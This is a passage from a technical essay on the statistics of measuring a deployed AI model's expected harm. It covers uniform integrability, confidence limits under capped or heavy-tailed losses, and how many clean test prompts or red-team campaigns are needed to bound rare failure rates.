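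The same construction can be added to any other distribution. Suppose a model's losses look harmless in a sample of n uses, but each use also carries a 1/(100n) probability of an extra loss of 100n dollars. The extra loss would be absent from the sample 99% of the time, yet it raises expected harm by $1. If it were 1,000 times larger, it would raise expected harm by $1,000. So no sample of losses, however large, can rule out such an extra loss by itself. The evaluator needs some outside reason to believe that it doesn't exist, such as a limit on what the model can damage.

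### The definition of uniform integrability

The 1/τ family lacks a common limit on how far out in the tail the mean can sit. Uniform integrability supplies one. For a family 𝒫 of candidate distributions, the condition is

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[X; X > m] → 0 as m → ∞.

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the largest value across the candidates. In the 1/τ family it equals 1 for every m, because when τ is below 1/m, the whole mean comes from losses above m.

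Mathematicians also apply the term to a sequence of losses X₁, X₂, …, and then the condition is

sup over i of E[Xᵢ; Xᵢ > m] → 0 as m → ∞.

Waudby-Smith, Larsson and Ramdas (2024), in *Distribution-uniform strong laws of large numbers*, warn against confusing the two senses. The family version fits an evaluator who doesn't know the model's distribution, while the sequence version fits a model whose distribution keeps changing.

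*Efficient prediction in L²-differentiable families of distributions* (2013) states an equivalent form of uniform integrability that is easier to argue about. A family is uniformly integrable if and only if its means have a common bound and, for every ε > 0, there is a probability a > 0 such that events less likely than a contribute less than ε to the mean under every candidate. The 1/τ family meets the first requirement but fails the second, because an event of probability τ accounts for the entire mean. For a deployed model, the second requirement becomes a claim such as "the worst one in a billion uses add at most $0.05 to expected harm per use, whichever candidate is right", with a similar claim for every smaller amount. A critic can dispute such a claim by describing a rarer and more expensive accident.

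Even if every candidate distribution has a tail index α above 1, there may be no sample size that is large enough for all of them. Consider Pareto losses with every α above 1, scaled so that the mean is always $1. Losses above $1,000 contribute 2% of the mean when α = 1.5, 39% when α = 1.1, and 89% when α = 1.01. The share approaches 100% as α approaches 1, so no sample size is large enough for the whole family. If the evaluator can justify assuming that α is at least 1.1, the family is uniformly integrable, but at α = 1.1 losses above $1 million still contribute 20% of the mean.

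### One sample size for every candidate

In 1951 the probabilist Kai Lai Chung took up a question from the statistician Abraham Wald, who wanted to know when the strong law holds uniformly over a family. Write μ_P for the mean under candidate P, and X̄ₖ for the average of the first k losses. Chung proved that if the family is uniformly integrable and the draws are independent and identically distributed, then for every tolerance ε > 0,

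sup over P in 𝒫 of P(|X̄ₖ − μ_P| ≥ ε for some k ≥ n) → 0 as n → ∞.

For example, the theorem guarantees that there is a single n for all candidates beyond which the average stays within $0.10 of the true mean with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the evaluator checks after every draw. To calculate n, the evaluator also needs an explicit bound on how fast E_P[X; X > m] falls as m grows.

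A proof in *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (2022), for averages at a fixed sample size and a family whose means all equal 1, shows where the condition does its work. Split the losses at the sample size n. The chance that any of the n losses exceeds n is at most n × P(X > n), which is at most E[X; X > n]. Discarding losses above n also lowers the mean by E[X; X > n]. Splitting the remaining losses again at √n shows that the variance of their average is at most

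E[X]/√n + E[X; X > √n].

All these quantities go to zero under any one candidate. Uniform integrability makes them go to zero for all candidates at a common rate.

Is the condition also necessary? Waudby-Smith and colleagues showed that it is, provided that we measure losses from their mean:

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[|X − μ_P|; |X − μ_P| > m] → 0 as m → ∞.

If this centred condition fails, no sample size works for the whole family. The proof counts the draws where the kth loss differs from the mean by more than k. The average just before or just after such a draw must be at least 1/2 away from the mean. However long the evaluator waits, there is some candidate for which the expected number of such draws still to come is above a fixed positive level. By a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma (a result that links the sum of the probabilities of events to the chance that any of them occurs), the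 chance of at least one such draw also stays above a positive level.

The centred and uncentred conditions can differ. If every use costs exactly c dollars, and c could be any whole number, a single draw reveals the mean, and the centred condition holds even though Chung's original, uncentred condition fails. This difference matters little for a deployed model. Chung had already shown that the uncentred condition is necessary when the medians have a common bound, and all the medians are zero if most uses cause no loss under every candidate distribution. An evaluator who wants the guarantee for such a model therefore has to justify assuming uniform integrability in its original form.

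An evaluator with a fixed budget needs the average to be close at only one sample size, so a weaker condition than uniform integrability might be enough. *An invariance principle for biased voter model interfaces* (2019) gives a law of large numbers for losses whose distribution changes with the sample size n. It requires that the means have a common bound and that the part of the mean from losses above t × n go to zero for every t > 0. In the 1/τ example with 10,000 draws, the only possible loss is 100 times the sample size and accounts for the entire mean. If a critic may choose the worst candidate for each n, the requirement again amounts to uniform integrability.

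The fixed-budget condition suggests checking how much of the expected harm one hopes to measure could come from losses larger than the sample size times that expected harm. With 1,000 draws in the database example, this threshold is $1,100, and $1.00 of the $1.10 expected harm comes from a loss far above it.

### Ways to secure uniform integrability

The most general test is *de la Vallée Poussin's criterion*. A family is uniformly integrable if and only if there is a function φ that grows faster than x, so that φ(x)/x → ∞, and a constant B with

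E_P[φ(X)] ≤ B for every P in 𝒫.

φ is like an insurance premium formula that charges more per dollar for larger losses. The family passes if, under some such formula, one finite premium is enough to cover every candidate.

In one direction, if φ(x) is at least R times x for all x above m, then E_P[X; X > m] is at most B/R, which we can make as small as we like by choosing m large enough. For the other direction, Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct φ. They choose rising thresholds x₁, x₂, … such that losses at or above xₙ contribute at most 1/n² to the mean under every candidate, then multiply each loss by one plus the number of thresholds it has reached. This raises the mean by at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64, while the multiplier grows without limit. The 1/τ family fails the test for every φ, because E[φ(X)] is at least τφ(1/τ). This equals φ(x)/x at x = 1/τ, so it goes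 to infinity as τ goes to zero.

Few people would work with φ directly. *Extracting information from random data* (Szabłowski, 2016) proves that either of two simpler conditions is enough: the losses share a bound on some moment above the first, or a single loss with a finite mean dominates them all. A cap on the losses is the simplest case of domination. A finite list of candidates also works if each has a finite mean, because the largest of finitely many quantities that go to zero also goes to zero.

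| Condition | Claim about the deployed model | What a critic could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Cap: X ≤ M | No single use can cause more than $M of harm | An action whose damage spreads beyond the enforced limit |
| Moment bound: E[X^p] ≤ A for some p > 1 | Very large losses are rare enough, under every candidate, to keep this moment below A | Comparable losses with a heavier tail |
| Domination: X ≤ Y, with E[Y] finite | Harm never exceeds that of a reference process whose mean loss is finite | A way for the model to do damage that the reference process could not |
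| A finite list of candidates | One of these few loss distributions is right | A plausible distribution that the list omits |
| Common bound on the mean only | Expected harm is at most $B under every candidate | Nothing, even if the claim is true, rules out the 1/τ family |

A cap on losses is the easiest of these conditions to defend when something outside the model enforces it. If a refund tool refuses any payment above $500 and allows one payment per conversation, the direct loss from a conversation cannot exceed $500. The claim is weaker if the assistant can also edit the customer database, because the refund limit doesn't cover losses from those edits. A contract that limits the developer's liability to $500 caps what the developer pays but does not cap the harm.

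Moment bounds are more flexible, and a two-line calculation shows what they buy. When X is above m and p is above 1, X is at most X^p/m^(p−1). Taking means gives

E[X; X > m] ≤ A/m^(p−1).

With p = 1.5 and an upper bound of A = 1,000 on the expected value of X^p (in the matching power of dollars), losses above $1 million add at most $1 to expected harm. The evaluator cannot establish A from the sample alone, because the sample average of X^1.5 can miss the same rare losses as the ordinary average. Justifying a value for A requires data on comparable losses or an argument about how damage spreads.

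Domination allows losses of any size, so long as some reference loss with a finite mean is always at least as large. It is enough to compare probabilities: at every size x, losses above x must be no more common than under the reference process. A company might argue that an agent with the same permissions as a human contractor causes large losses no more often than contractors do, and that contractors' losses have a finite mean. A critic could reply that contractors don't make the same mistake in 10,000 accounts within a minute. (If the harm from those 10,000 accounts comes from one use, this is an objection to the claim about the size of losses. If it comes from 10,000 separate uses, it is an objection to independence.)

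### Models that change during sampling

Developers update their models, connect new tools and gain new kinds of users, so successive losses may come from different distributions. For this situation, Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, give a law that includes the standard result for independent losses. If X₁, X₂, … are independent and uniformly integrable, then

(X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n − (E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ])/n → 0 in probability.

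The chance that the gap between the average sampled loss and expected harm exceeds any fixed tolerance goes to zero as the sample grows. If all the losses have the same distribution, the condition requires only that the mean be finite.

If the model is updated during sampling, the average loss converges to the mean of the expected harms over all uses so far, which changes as new versions are deployed. For example, if an old version caused an expected harm of $1 per use over 900,000 uses, and the current version causes $5 per use over the next 100,000, the average over the million uses will be close to $1.40. This is a good estimate of past harm per use but a poor estimate of the harm from leaving the current version online. Applying the average to the next version also requires assuming that its expected harm will be similar, which doesn't follow from any law of large numbers.

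Without uniform integrability, even the estimate of past harm can fail. Suppose developers give a model more authority as they make it more reliable, so that its kth use causes a loss of k² dollars with probability 1/k² and no loss otherwise. Expected harm is $1 on every use. The expected number of losses after the thousandth use is about 1/1,000, so there is about a 99.9% chance that no more occur. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the total number of losses is finite with probability 1. The average of the sampled losses therefore converges to zero rather than $1.

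To exclude this pattern, a developer could claim that losses above $1 million will contribute less than $0.05 to expected harm per use under every version it releases, and that for any smaller amount, some higher threshold will keep the contribution below that amount. Others could dispute this claim each time the model gains a new permission. A fixed cap on losses that stays in place through every update would exclude the pattern, but a cap that the developer raises with each release might not, because the losses in the example also stay within a rising cap, with the kth loss never exceeding k² dollars.

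Statisticians also rely on uniform integrability when they fit a model of the losses instead of averaging them. *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data* (2025) uses it to prove that fitted parameters converge when observations come from different distributions. Hansen and Lee note that the condition can be relaxed to apply to an average over the sequence instead of to the worst single use, so a few extreme uses need not prevent convergence.

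*On strong law of large numbers for non identically distributed random variables* (Kozlov and Veretennikov, 2025) goes further and allows some losses to have infinite means, if they are infrequent enough. How infrequent depends on how heavy their tails are. If the square roots of those losses have a finite mean and a common tail bound, there can be about √n of them among the first n uses, or 1,000 in the first million. The other losses need finite means and a common bound on their averaged tails.

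This theorem should give an evaluator little reassurance, because the average can converge to a number that isn't expected harm. Here it converges to the mean of the ordinary losses, even though the expected loss from each of the other 1,000 uses is infinite. If the model controls something important in those uses, the average leaves out what the evaluator most needs to know.

Dependence between losses can also keep the average from converging to expected harm. Hansen and Lee allow any amount of dependence within a cluster of observations, provided that clusters are independent of each other and the largest cluster's share of the sample goes to zero. Otherwise a single cluster can dominate the average. For example, suppose 20% of uses depend on one software library, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker compromises it during the test period, at a cost of $5 for each of those uses. The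 library's expected contribution to the average is $0.10, but it adds either $0 or $1, even if the sample includes a million more uses from the same period.

The average converges here only if no single component, customer or attack affects a fixed share of uses as the deployment grows. That condition seems hard to defend for a widely used model whose customers rely on the same few cloud services. Sampling over many separate periods would help if attacks in different periods are independent.

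### From lower failure rates to lower expected harm

Developers often show that a failure has become rarer from one version of a model to the next, and it is natural to infer that expected harm is falling too. *Vitali's theorem* gives the exact condition for that inference in the limit. Let Xₙ be the loss from a use of the nth version, and suppose all the means are finite. Then

E|Xₙ − X| → 0 if and only if Xₙ → X in probability and the sequence Xₙ is uniformly integrable.

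If the probability of any loss goes to zero, the loss Xₙ converges to zero in probability. By Vitali's theorem, expected harm then goes to zero if and only if the losses are uniformly integrable. Without this condition, expected harm can stay constant as failures become rarer, as it does in the 1/τ family. For example, if one version loses $1,000 in 1 use out of 1,000 and its successor loses $1,000,000 in 1 use out of 1,000,000, expected harm is $1 per use for both, even though the successor fails a thousandth as often.

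How much a lower failure rate guarantees depends on what else the evaluator can defend. With a cap of M,

E[X] ≤ M × P(X > 0),

so a thousandfold fall in the probability of a loss lowers this upper bound a thousandfold. With a cap of $10,000 and losses in one use out of a million, expected harm is at most $0.01. A common bound A on E[X^1.5] gives much less. By Hölder's inequality,

E[X] ≤ A^(2/3) × P(X > 0)^(1/3),

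and the same thousandfold fall lowers the bound only tenfold. This isn't an artefact of a loose inequality. A loss of τ^(−2/3) with probability τ keeps E[X^1.5] at 1, and its mean, τ^(1/3), really does fall only tenfold when τ falls a thousandfold. With nothing but a common bound on the mean, the fall in the failure rate guarantees no reduction at all.

The same reasoning applies to improving a simulator. Let Xₙ be the loss from a query in the simulator's nth version, and X the loss from the same query in real use. Engineers may get the two to agree on a fraction of queries that approaches 1, so that Xₙ converges to X in probability. But if the simulator still records no loss on one query in a million, and that query deletes a $1,000,000 database in real use, the simulated expected harm is $1 per query too low. An evaluator who infers that this gap will close as the simulator improves has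 to argue that the losses it misses don't get larger as they become rarer.

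## How large a sample is needed, and what it can guarantee

A developer decides on release after a fixed number of tests, so an evaluator needs to state what that sample shows about expected harm, usually with a confidence limit. A 95% *upper limit* is a number calculated from the sample that is at least as large as the expected harm in at least 95% of samples. A 95% *lower limit* is no larger than the expected harm in at least 95% of samples. Each guarantee must hold for every candidate loss distribution. Both assume independent draws from the deployment distribution, a condition most red-team tests do not meet.

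### No upper limit without an assumption about the tail

The sample average fails for the 1/τ family at every sample size. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no other method can solve the problem of rare, large losses either. If an evaluator knows only that losses are never negative and have a finite mean, an upper limit on the mean that is valid for all such distributions must be infinite in at least 95% of samples, even if the model under test never causes a loss.

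Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof. (Their theorem is about data with no bound in either direction, but this half of the argument only needs losses with no upper bound.) Let P be the true distribution, with mean μ, and pick any larger number y. Now build a second distribution P′, which draws from P most of the time but with a small probability ε produces a loss of

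μ + (y − μ)/ε.

The mean of P′ is exactly y. In n draws from P′, the chance of seeing the huge loss is at most nε, and a sample without it looks just like a sample from P. With 10,000 draws and ε at one in a billion, that chance is at most 0.001%.

Since the upper limit is valid under P′, it is at least y in 95% of samples from P′, and therefore in at least 95% − nε of samples from P. We can make ε as small and y as large as we like, so the limit must be infinite in at least 95% of samples from P. An evaluator could do equally well without looking at the data, by reporting a limit of infinity 95% of the time and zero the rest.

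Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, state the theorem for tests, which are closer to a release decision. Suppose a regulator certifies a model when a test indicates that its expected harm is below $1 per use, and the test may wrongly certify a model that doesn't meet this limit at most 5% of the time. Without an assumption that restricts the tail of the losses, the test will also certify a completely harmless model at most 5% of the time.

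Engineers who verify software by simulation face the same problem. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools that estimate a system's average loss from random runs. Many of these tools rely on the normal approximation and are wrong more often than their stated error rates. No statistical method can guarantee its stated error rate when losses are unbounded and the shape of their distribution is unknown, so Budde and colleagues first derive a bound from the structure of the system and then apply statistics. For a deployed AI model, one would look for such a bound in the model's permissions.

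### Lower limits on expected harm

A sample can give a lower limit on expected harm because losses are never negative. A huge loss that the sample missed would only raise the expected harm, so it cannot make the lower limit wrong.

Markov's inequality gives the simplest lower limit on expected harm, μ. The sample average is never negative and its mean is μ, so it reaches 20μ in at most 5% of samples. With 95% confidence, then, μ is at least a twentieth of the sample average, whatever the shape of the tail.

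We can see why the same method fails in the other direction by treating expected harm as the area under the curve P(X > x). By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, we can be 95% confident that the true curve is nowhere more than √(ln 20/(2n)) below the curve observed in the sample. The same margin applies separately above the observed curve. If we subtract the margin from the observed curve, the remaining area is a valid lower limit on expected harm, which Budde and colleagues recommend because it converges to the true mean. If we add the margin instead, the raised curve never drops below the margin, so the area under it is infinite.

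In the database example, one sample in 1,000 includes the lost database. The average loss in that sample is about $1,000, so Markov's limit is $50, far above the true average of $1.10. The guarantee still holds, because a 95% limit can be wrong in up to 50 samples out of 1,000.

Sharper tests do much better than Markov's inequality when there are several losses. If 10 of 1,000 uses cost $100 each, Markov's limit is $0.05, while Gaffke's method (explained below) gives $0.54. Zhu and Duchi prove that two further tests are valid for any non-negative losses, and work out how much danger any test can detect without tail assumptions. For a model from the 1/τ family, no test has much chance of detecting the harm when n is far below 1/τ.

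A sample can therefore show that a model is dangerous only if some of the dangerous losses appear in it. If no sampled use caused a loss, the lower limit on expected harm is zero and the upper limit is infinite, so testing alone can never establish that a model is safe.

### With a cap on losses

If no single use can cause more than M of harm, finite upper limits exist. Hoeffding's inequality gives the classic interval, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use for bounded data. With losses between 0 and M, and error probability δ, it is

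X̄ ± M × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For an upper limit alone, 1/δ replaces 2/δ. With M = $10 million, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about $122,000 per use. For a given δ, the margin depends only on M and n, so it is no smaller when the sample contains no losses.

A clean sample deserves a much better limit. If each use causes a loss with probability p, then n independent uses are all free of loss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

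p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. Each loss is at most M, so the 95% upper limit on expected harm is about 3M/n. For M = $10 million and n = 10,000, that is $3,000 per use.

| Cap per use | Upper limit after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.15 | 1,500 |
| $10,000 | $3 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | $300 | 3 million |
| $10 million | $3,000 | 30 million |

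(Hoeffding's interval would need 150 trillion trials to reach $1 with the $10 million cap.)

No valid 95% upper limit on expected harm can be lower than 3M/n after a clean sample. A model that loses the full M with probability slightly below 3/n will pass n trials cleanly slightly more than 5% of the time, so a method that then gave a limit below that model's expected harm would be wrong too often. How far a clean result should shift someone's belief about the failure rate depends on what they believed before.

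The $3,000 limit assumes that the 10,000 outputs are independent and that the scoring catches every loss. If the outputs come from 100 prompts, and only the prompts are independent, the limit the evaluator can claim rises to about $300,000. If the scoring catches only 90% of losses, the limit rises by a ninth.

Knowing where the cap applies can save a great many trials. Suppose 1 use in 1,000 gives the model access to something worth $10 million, and a $500 limit applies to all the others. An evaluator who runs 10,000 clean trials on each kind of use, at 97.5% confidence each, can claim a combined limit of about $3.90. The same 20,000 trials drawn at random from all traffic, without using this information, give $1,500. (The evaluator does have to know the 1-in-1,000 share, or have a defensible upper bound on it.)

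Most samples contain some losses, and for those there are two modern methods worth knowing about. The first is the *betting interval*. To test whether expected harm could be as high as m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each draw that the loss will be below m. A stake t between 0 and 1 multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − t + t × (M − X)/(M − m).

If expected harm is m or more, this factor has a mean of at most 1, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So if it reaches $20, the evaluator can rule out expected harm of m or more with 95% confidence. After n clean draws at full stake, the wealth is (1 − m/M)^(−n), which passes 20 at about m = 3M/n, the same limit as before. But a gambler who stakes everything goes broke at the first loss of size M, so practical versions stake less.

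Gaffke proposed the second method in 2005. The evaluator adds one imaginary loss of M to the n observed losses, then repeatedly averages the n + 1 numbers with random weights that add up to one, every such set of weights being equally likely. The 95th percentile of these averages is the upper limit. (A lower limit uses an imaginary loss of zero and the 5th percentile, so it requires no cap.) If all the observed losses are zero, each average is M times the imaginary loss's weight. That weight is below about 3/n 95% of the time, so the upper limit is again about 3M/n, and any observed loss above zero raises it.

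In 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved that Gaffke's limit is valid at every sample size, which had been an open problem for two decades. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) then showed in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the usual normal interval for large samples, and that it stays efficient when the required confidence rises with the sample size. They also found that other valid rules beat it slightly for some samples, but they don't expect the improvement to matter much in practice.

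*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared these intervals on losses of 0, half the cap or the full cap, across 3,321 choices of the three probabilities. For nominal 95% intervals, the table shows the lowest coverage (how often the interval contained the true mean in the worst case) and the mean width as a share of the cap.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 5 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Mean width, n = 30 |
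|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 99.1% | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Student's t (ordinary error bars) | 6.1% | 31.4% | 0.251 |

The betting method is valid, and its figure of 94.6% reflects approximations in the calculation. Ordinary error bars are only 6% narrower than Gaffke's interval, and in the worst case they are nearly always wrong. In that case there are two possible values, one of which has a probability of 1 in 80. Five draws miss the rare value 94% of the time, and the error bar then has zero width because all five draws are equal.

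Zhu and Duchi note that betting remains valid when a draw's distribution depends on earlier draws, as long as the mean given those draws still satisfies the hypothesis under test. This is an advantage over Gaffke's method, whose proof assumes independent draws.

### With a bound on a moment

Because damage can spread, an evaluator sometimes can't defend any cap on the loss but is willing to assume a bound on one of its moments. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (*Can we have it all?*, 2025) assume a bound on the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. They widen the normal interval just enough to make it valid at every sample size, and the extra width vanishes as n grows.

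A bound on kurtosis is a strong assumption when failures are rare. A loss of fixed size that occurs with probability τ has a kurtosis of about 1/τ, so the kurtosis in the database example is about a million. Assuming a kurtosis below 1,000 roughly means assuming that the losses that matter occur more often than once in 1,000 uses.

A weaker assumption, which permits infinite variance, is that E|X − μ|^p is at most A for some p between 1 and 2. The standard estimator here is *median-of-means*, which splits the sample into k equal blocks, averages the losses in each block, and takes the median of the k averages. One enormous loss distorts only the average of the block that contains it, and the median is far from μ only when about half the block averages are.

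Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the rate. With k = 8 ln(2/δ) blocks, rounded up (30 blocks for 95% confidence), the error is at most

8 × A^(1/p) × (12 ln(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p)

with probability at least 1 − δ. They also give a lower bound, by which no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all distributions with the same moment. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) derives a deviation bound of the same order from a one-sided moment.

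In the database example, E|X − μ|^1.5 is about 1,000. With p = 1.5 and a million sampled uses, the formula guarantees an error of at most $26, and reducing that to $1 would take 18 billion uses. If the evaluator can justify a cap of $1 million on the loss from a single use, a million uses that include one lost database give an upper limit of about $5 on the expected loss, so even this rather generous cap is more useful than the moment bound.

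An evaluator should be wary of reporting a median-of-means as the estimate of expected harm, because the method is designed to resist outliers, and here an outlier accounts for most of the expected harm. A million uses contain about one lost database, which affects only one of the 30 blocks, so the median is about $0.10. The guarantee still holds, because $0.10 is within $26 of the true value, $1.10. With only 1,000 uses, most blocks don't contain even a small breakage, and the estimate is zero.

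Median-of-means also offers less benefit than one might expect at ordinary confidence levels. When the variance σ² is finite, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the plain average of n samples by σ/√(δn) with confidence 1 − δ. The corresponding bound for median-of-means is σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n), which is smaller only when the required confidence is above about 99.4%.

### How the tail slows the sample average

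For Pareto losses, the size of the largest loss explains how fast the plain average converges. About one loss in n exceeds θ × n^(1/α), so the largest of n losses is usually around that size. When α is between 1 and 2, this one loss is comparable to the whole deviation of the sum from its mean. Dividing by n gives an error for the average that shrinks like

n^(1/α)/n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

An evaluator needs 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data to halve the error. That is 8 times at α = 1.5 and 2,048 times at α = 1.1, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite.

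Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove a version of this for whole families of distributions. For q from 1 up to 2, the error vanishes faster than n^(−(1 − 1/q)) uniformly over the family if and only if |X − μ|^q is uniformly integrable over the family. A Pareto loss with α = 1.5 meets this condition for any q below 1.5, but not for q = 1.5, because that moment is infinite.

Heavy tails make the error larger to begin with, as well as slower to shrink as the sample grows. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* tabulates how many observations it takes to match the precision of 30 normally distributed ones, using stable distributions (the limits that sums of heavy-tailed losses approach). For one-tailed losses, it takes 737 observations at α = 1.5 and 1.88 million at α = 1.25.

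Even when losses have finite variance, their average can take many draws to become approximately normal. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) defines a measure, κ, of how slowly the average settles over a given number of draws. It is 0 for normal data and approaches 1 as extra data stops helping. Taleb considers the normal approximation highly unreliable when κ is above 0.15. Pareto losses have finite variance at α = 3 and α = 4, but their κ over 100 draws is still 0.28 and 0.21, respectively.

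### Why a typical sample looks too safe

For any continuous distribution, the next loss exceeds all n losses so far with probability 1/(n + 1). A heavy tail doesn't change this probability, but it makes the record-breaking loss much larger. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, uses this to calculate the "hidden" part of the mean, which comes from losses larger than any in the sample. For a Pareto distribution, its expected share of the mean is

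Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(−(1 − 1/α)),

where the factor Γ(2 − 1/α), a value of the gamma function, is between 0.88 and 1.

| α | Data needed to halve the error | Hidden share, n = 100 | Hidden share, n = 10,000 | Hidden share, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 19% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 37% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 63% | 41% | 27% |

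If only the severity is Pareto, n is the number of harmful failures, not the number of uses. The n = 100 column therefore applies to a test of 10,000 uses in which 1% cause harm. At α = 1.1, losses within the range observed in such a test account for little more than a third of the mean severity.

In Taleb's simulation with α = 1.25 and 1,000 draws, the sample average was below the true mean about 80% of the time, although it is unbiased.

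Ordinary error bars don't show that a sample has missed a rare, large loss, because they are calculated from the same sample. When such a loss is missing, both the average and the estimated standard deviation are too small. In the database example, a typical sample of 1,000 uses has an average of $0.10 and a standard error of about $0.03, so the usual 95% interval runs from $0.04 to $0.16, while the true value is $1.10. A 95% interval computed this way contains the true value only when the sample includes a lost database, which happens in about 0.1% of samples.

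Increasing the sample to 10,000 uses narrows the typical interval to between $0.08 and $0.12, but intervals from samples of this size contain the true expected loss only about 1% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't help much. Two teams that each sample 1,000 uses will both miss the lost database 99.8% of the time, and their intervals will usually overlap.

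## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Most tests contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but an evaluator can still learn something about its probability. A test without failures is evidence, though often weak, that the probability is low. The evaluator can also make failures more frequent in the test than they would be in use, or extrapolate from the queries that come closest to failing.

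### What a clean result shows

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Kaur asks how far the same result should shift someone's belief. Suppose the failure rate is either p, which would be unacceptable, or a smaller rate rp, with r between 0 and 1. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − rp)ⁿ at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

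Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

Suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and never fails. The likelihood ratio Λ of a 0.1% failure rate to a 0.05% rate is then 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the result doesn't help distinguish the two rates. Someone who thought the rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance.

To cut the odds by a chosen factor, set Λ equal to a target τ and solve for n:

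n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)) ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

At p = 1% and r = 0.5, a tenfold cut (τ = 0.1) requires 458 clean prompts. This number is proportional to 1/p, as the table of Kaur's figures for r = 0.5 shows.

| What the clean run should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
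| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 1% chance of getting through 458 prompts without a failure, and a model that fails on 0.5% has a 10% chance. A clean run therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of ten. But a clean run is unlikely at either rate, so an evaluator who sees one should suspect that the true rate is lower than both.

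Kaur also turns the formula around to find the rarest failure that a given budget can address. With 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if p is below

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000.

For a tenfold cut, the boundary is about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur argues that if a kind of catastrophic misuse is rarer than this, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind is that rare, since nobody has measured most of those rates. A stricter judge could raise a category's rate above the boundary by flagging borderline answers too, but developers would then be estimating the rate of something milder.

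A single failure is also often weak evidence. One failure in 520 prompts raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of 1.54. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers the odds on the higher rate about sevenfold, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

How small Λ should be depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule sets the threshold at τ = 1/(L × O), where O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. With even odds and L = 100, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. Applying the rule requires a value for L, however, which depends on how much damage the failures do.

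### How eight test suites measure up

Kaur audited eight published suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. For seven of the eight, the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate produces no failures is less than 5%. At a 0.1% failure rate, that chance is 59% for AdvBench and 73% for StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 harmful requests. At 0.01%, it is 81% even for the largest suite.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. A laboratory needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%, and with the largest suite it is 59%.

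The failure rates in this audit are assumed, and only the sizes come from the suites. One of the eight suites tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so the audit compares the suites' size, not their quality. It also treats prompts as independent, which makes the suites look more informative than they are. Such calculations are hard to repeat from developers' own reports. In nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one measure reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

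### Why skilled elicitation can beat volume

The likelihood ratio also applies to red teams that adapt their approach as they go. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole red-team campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. If n independent campaigns find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

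If a red-team campaign succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 against an unsafe model and q₀ = 0.1 against an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed set of prompts that distinguishes a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds by the same factor. But if q₀ is 0.85, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because the campaign would usually succeed against an acceptable model too. The attack success rate on an unsafe model estimates only q₁, which is the same for both campaigns.

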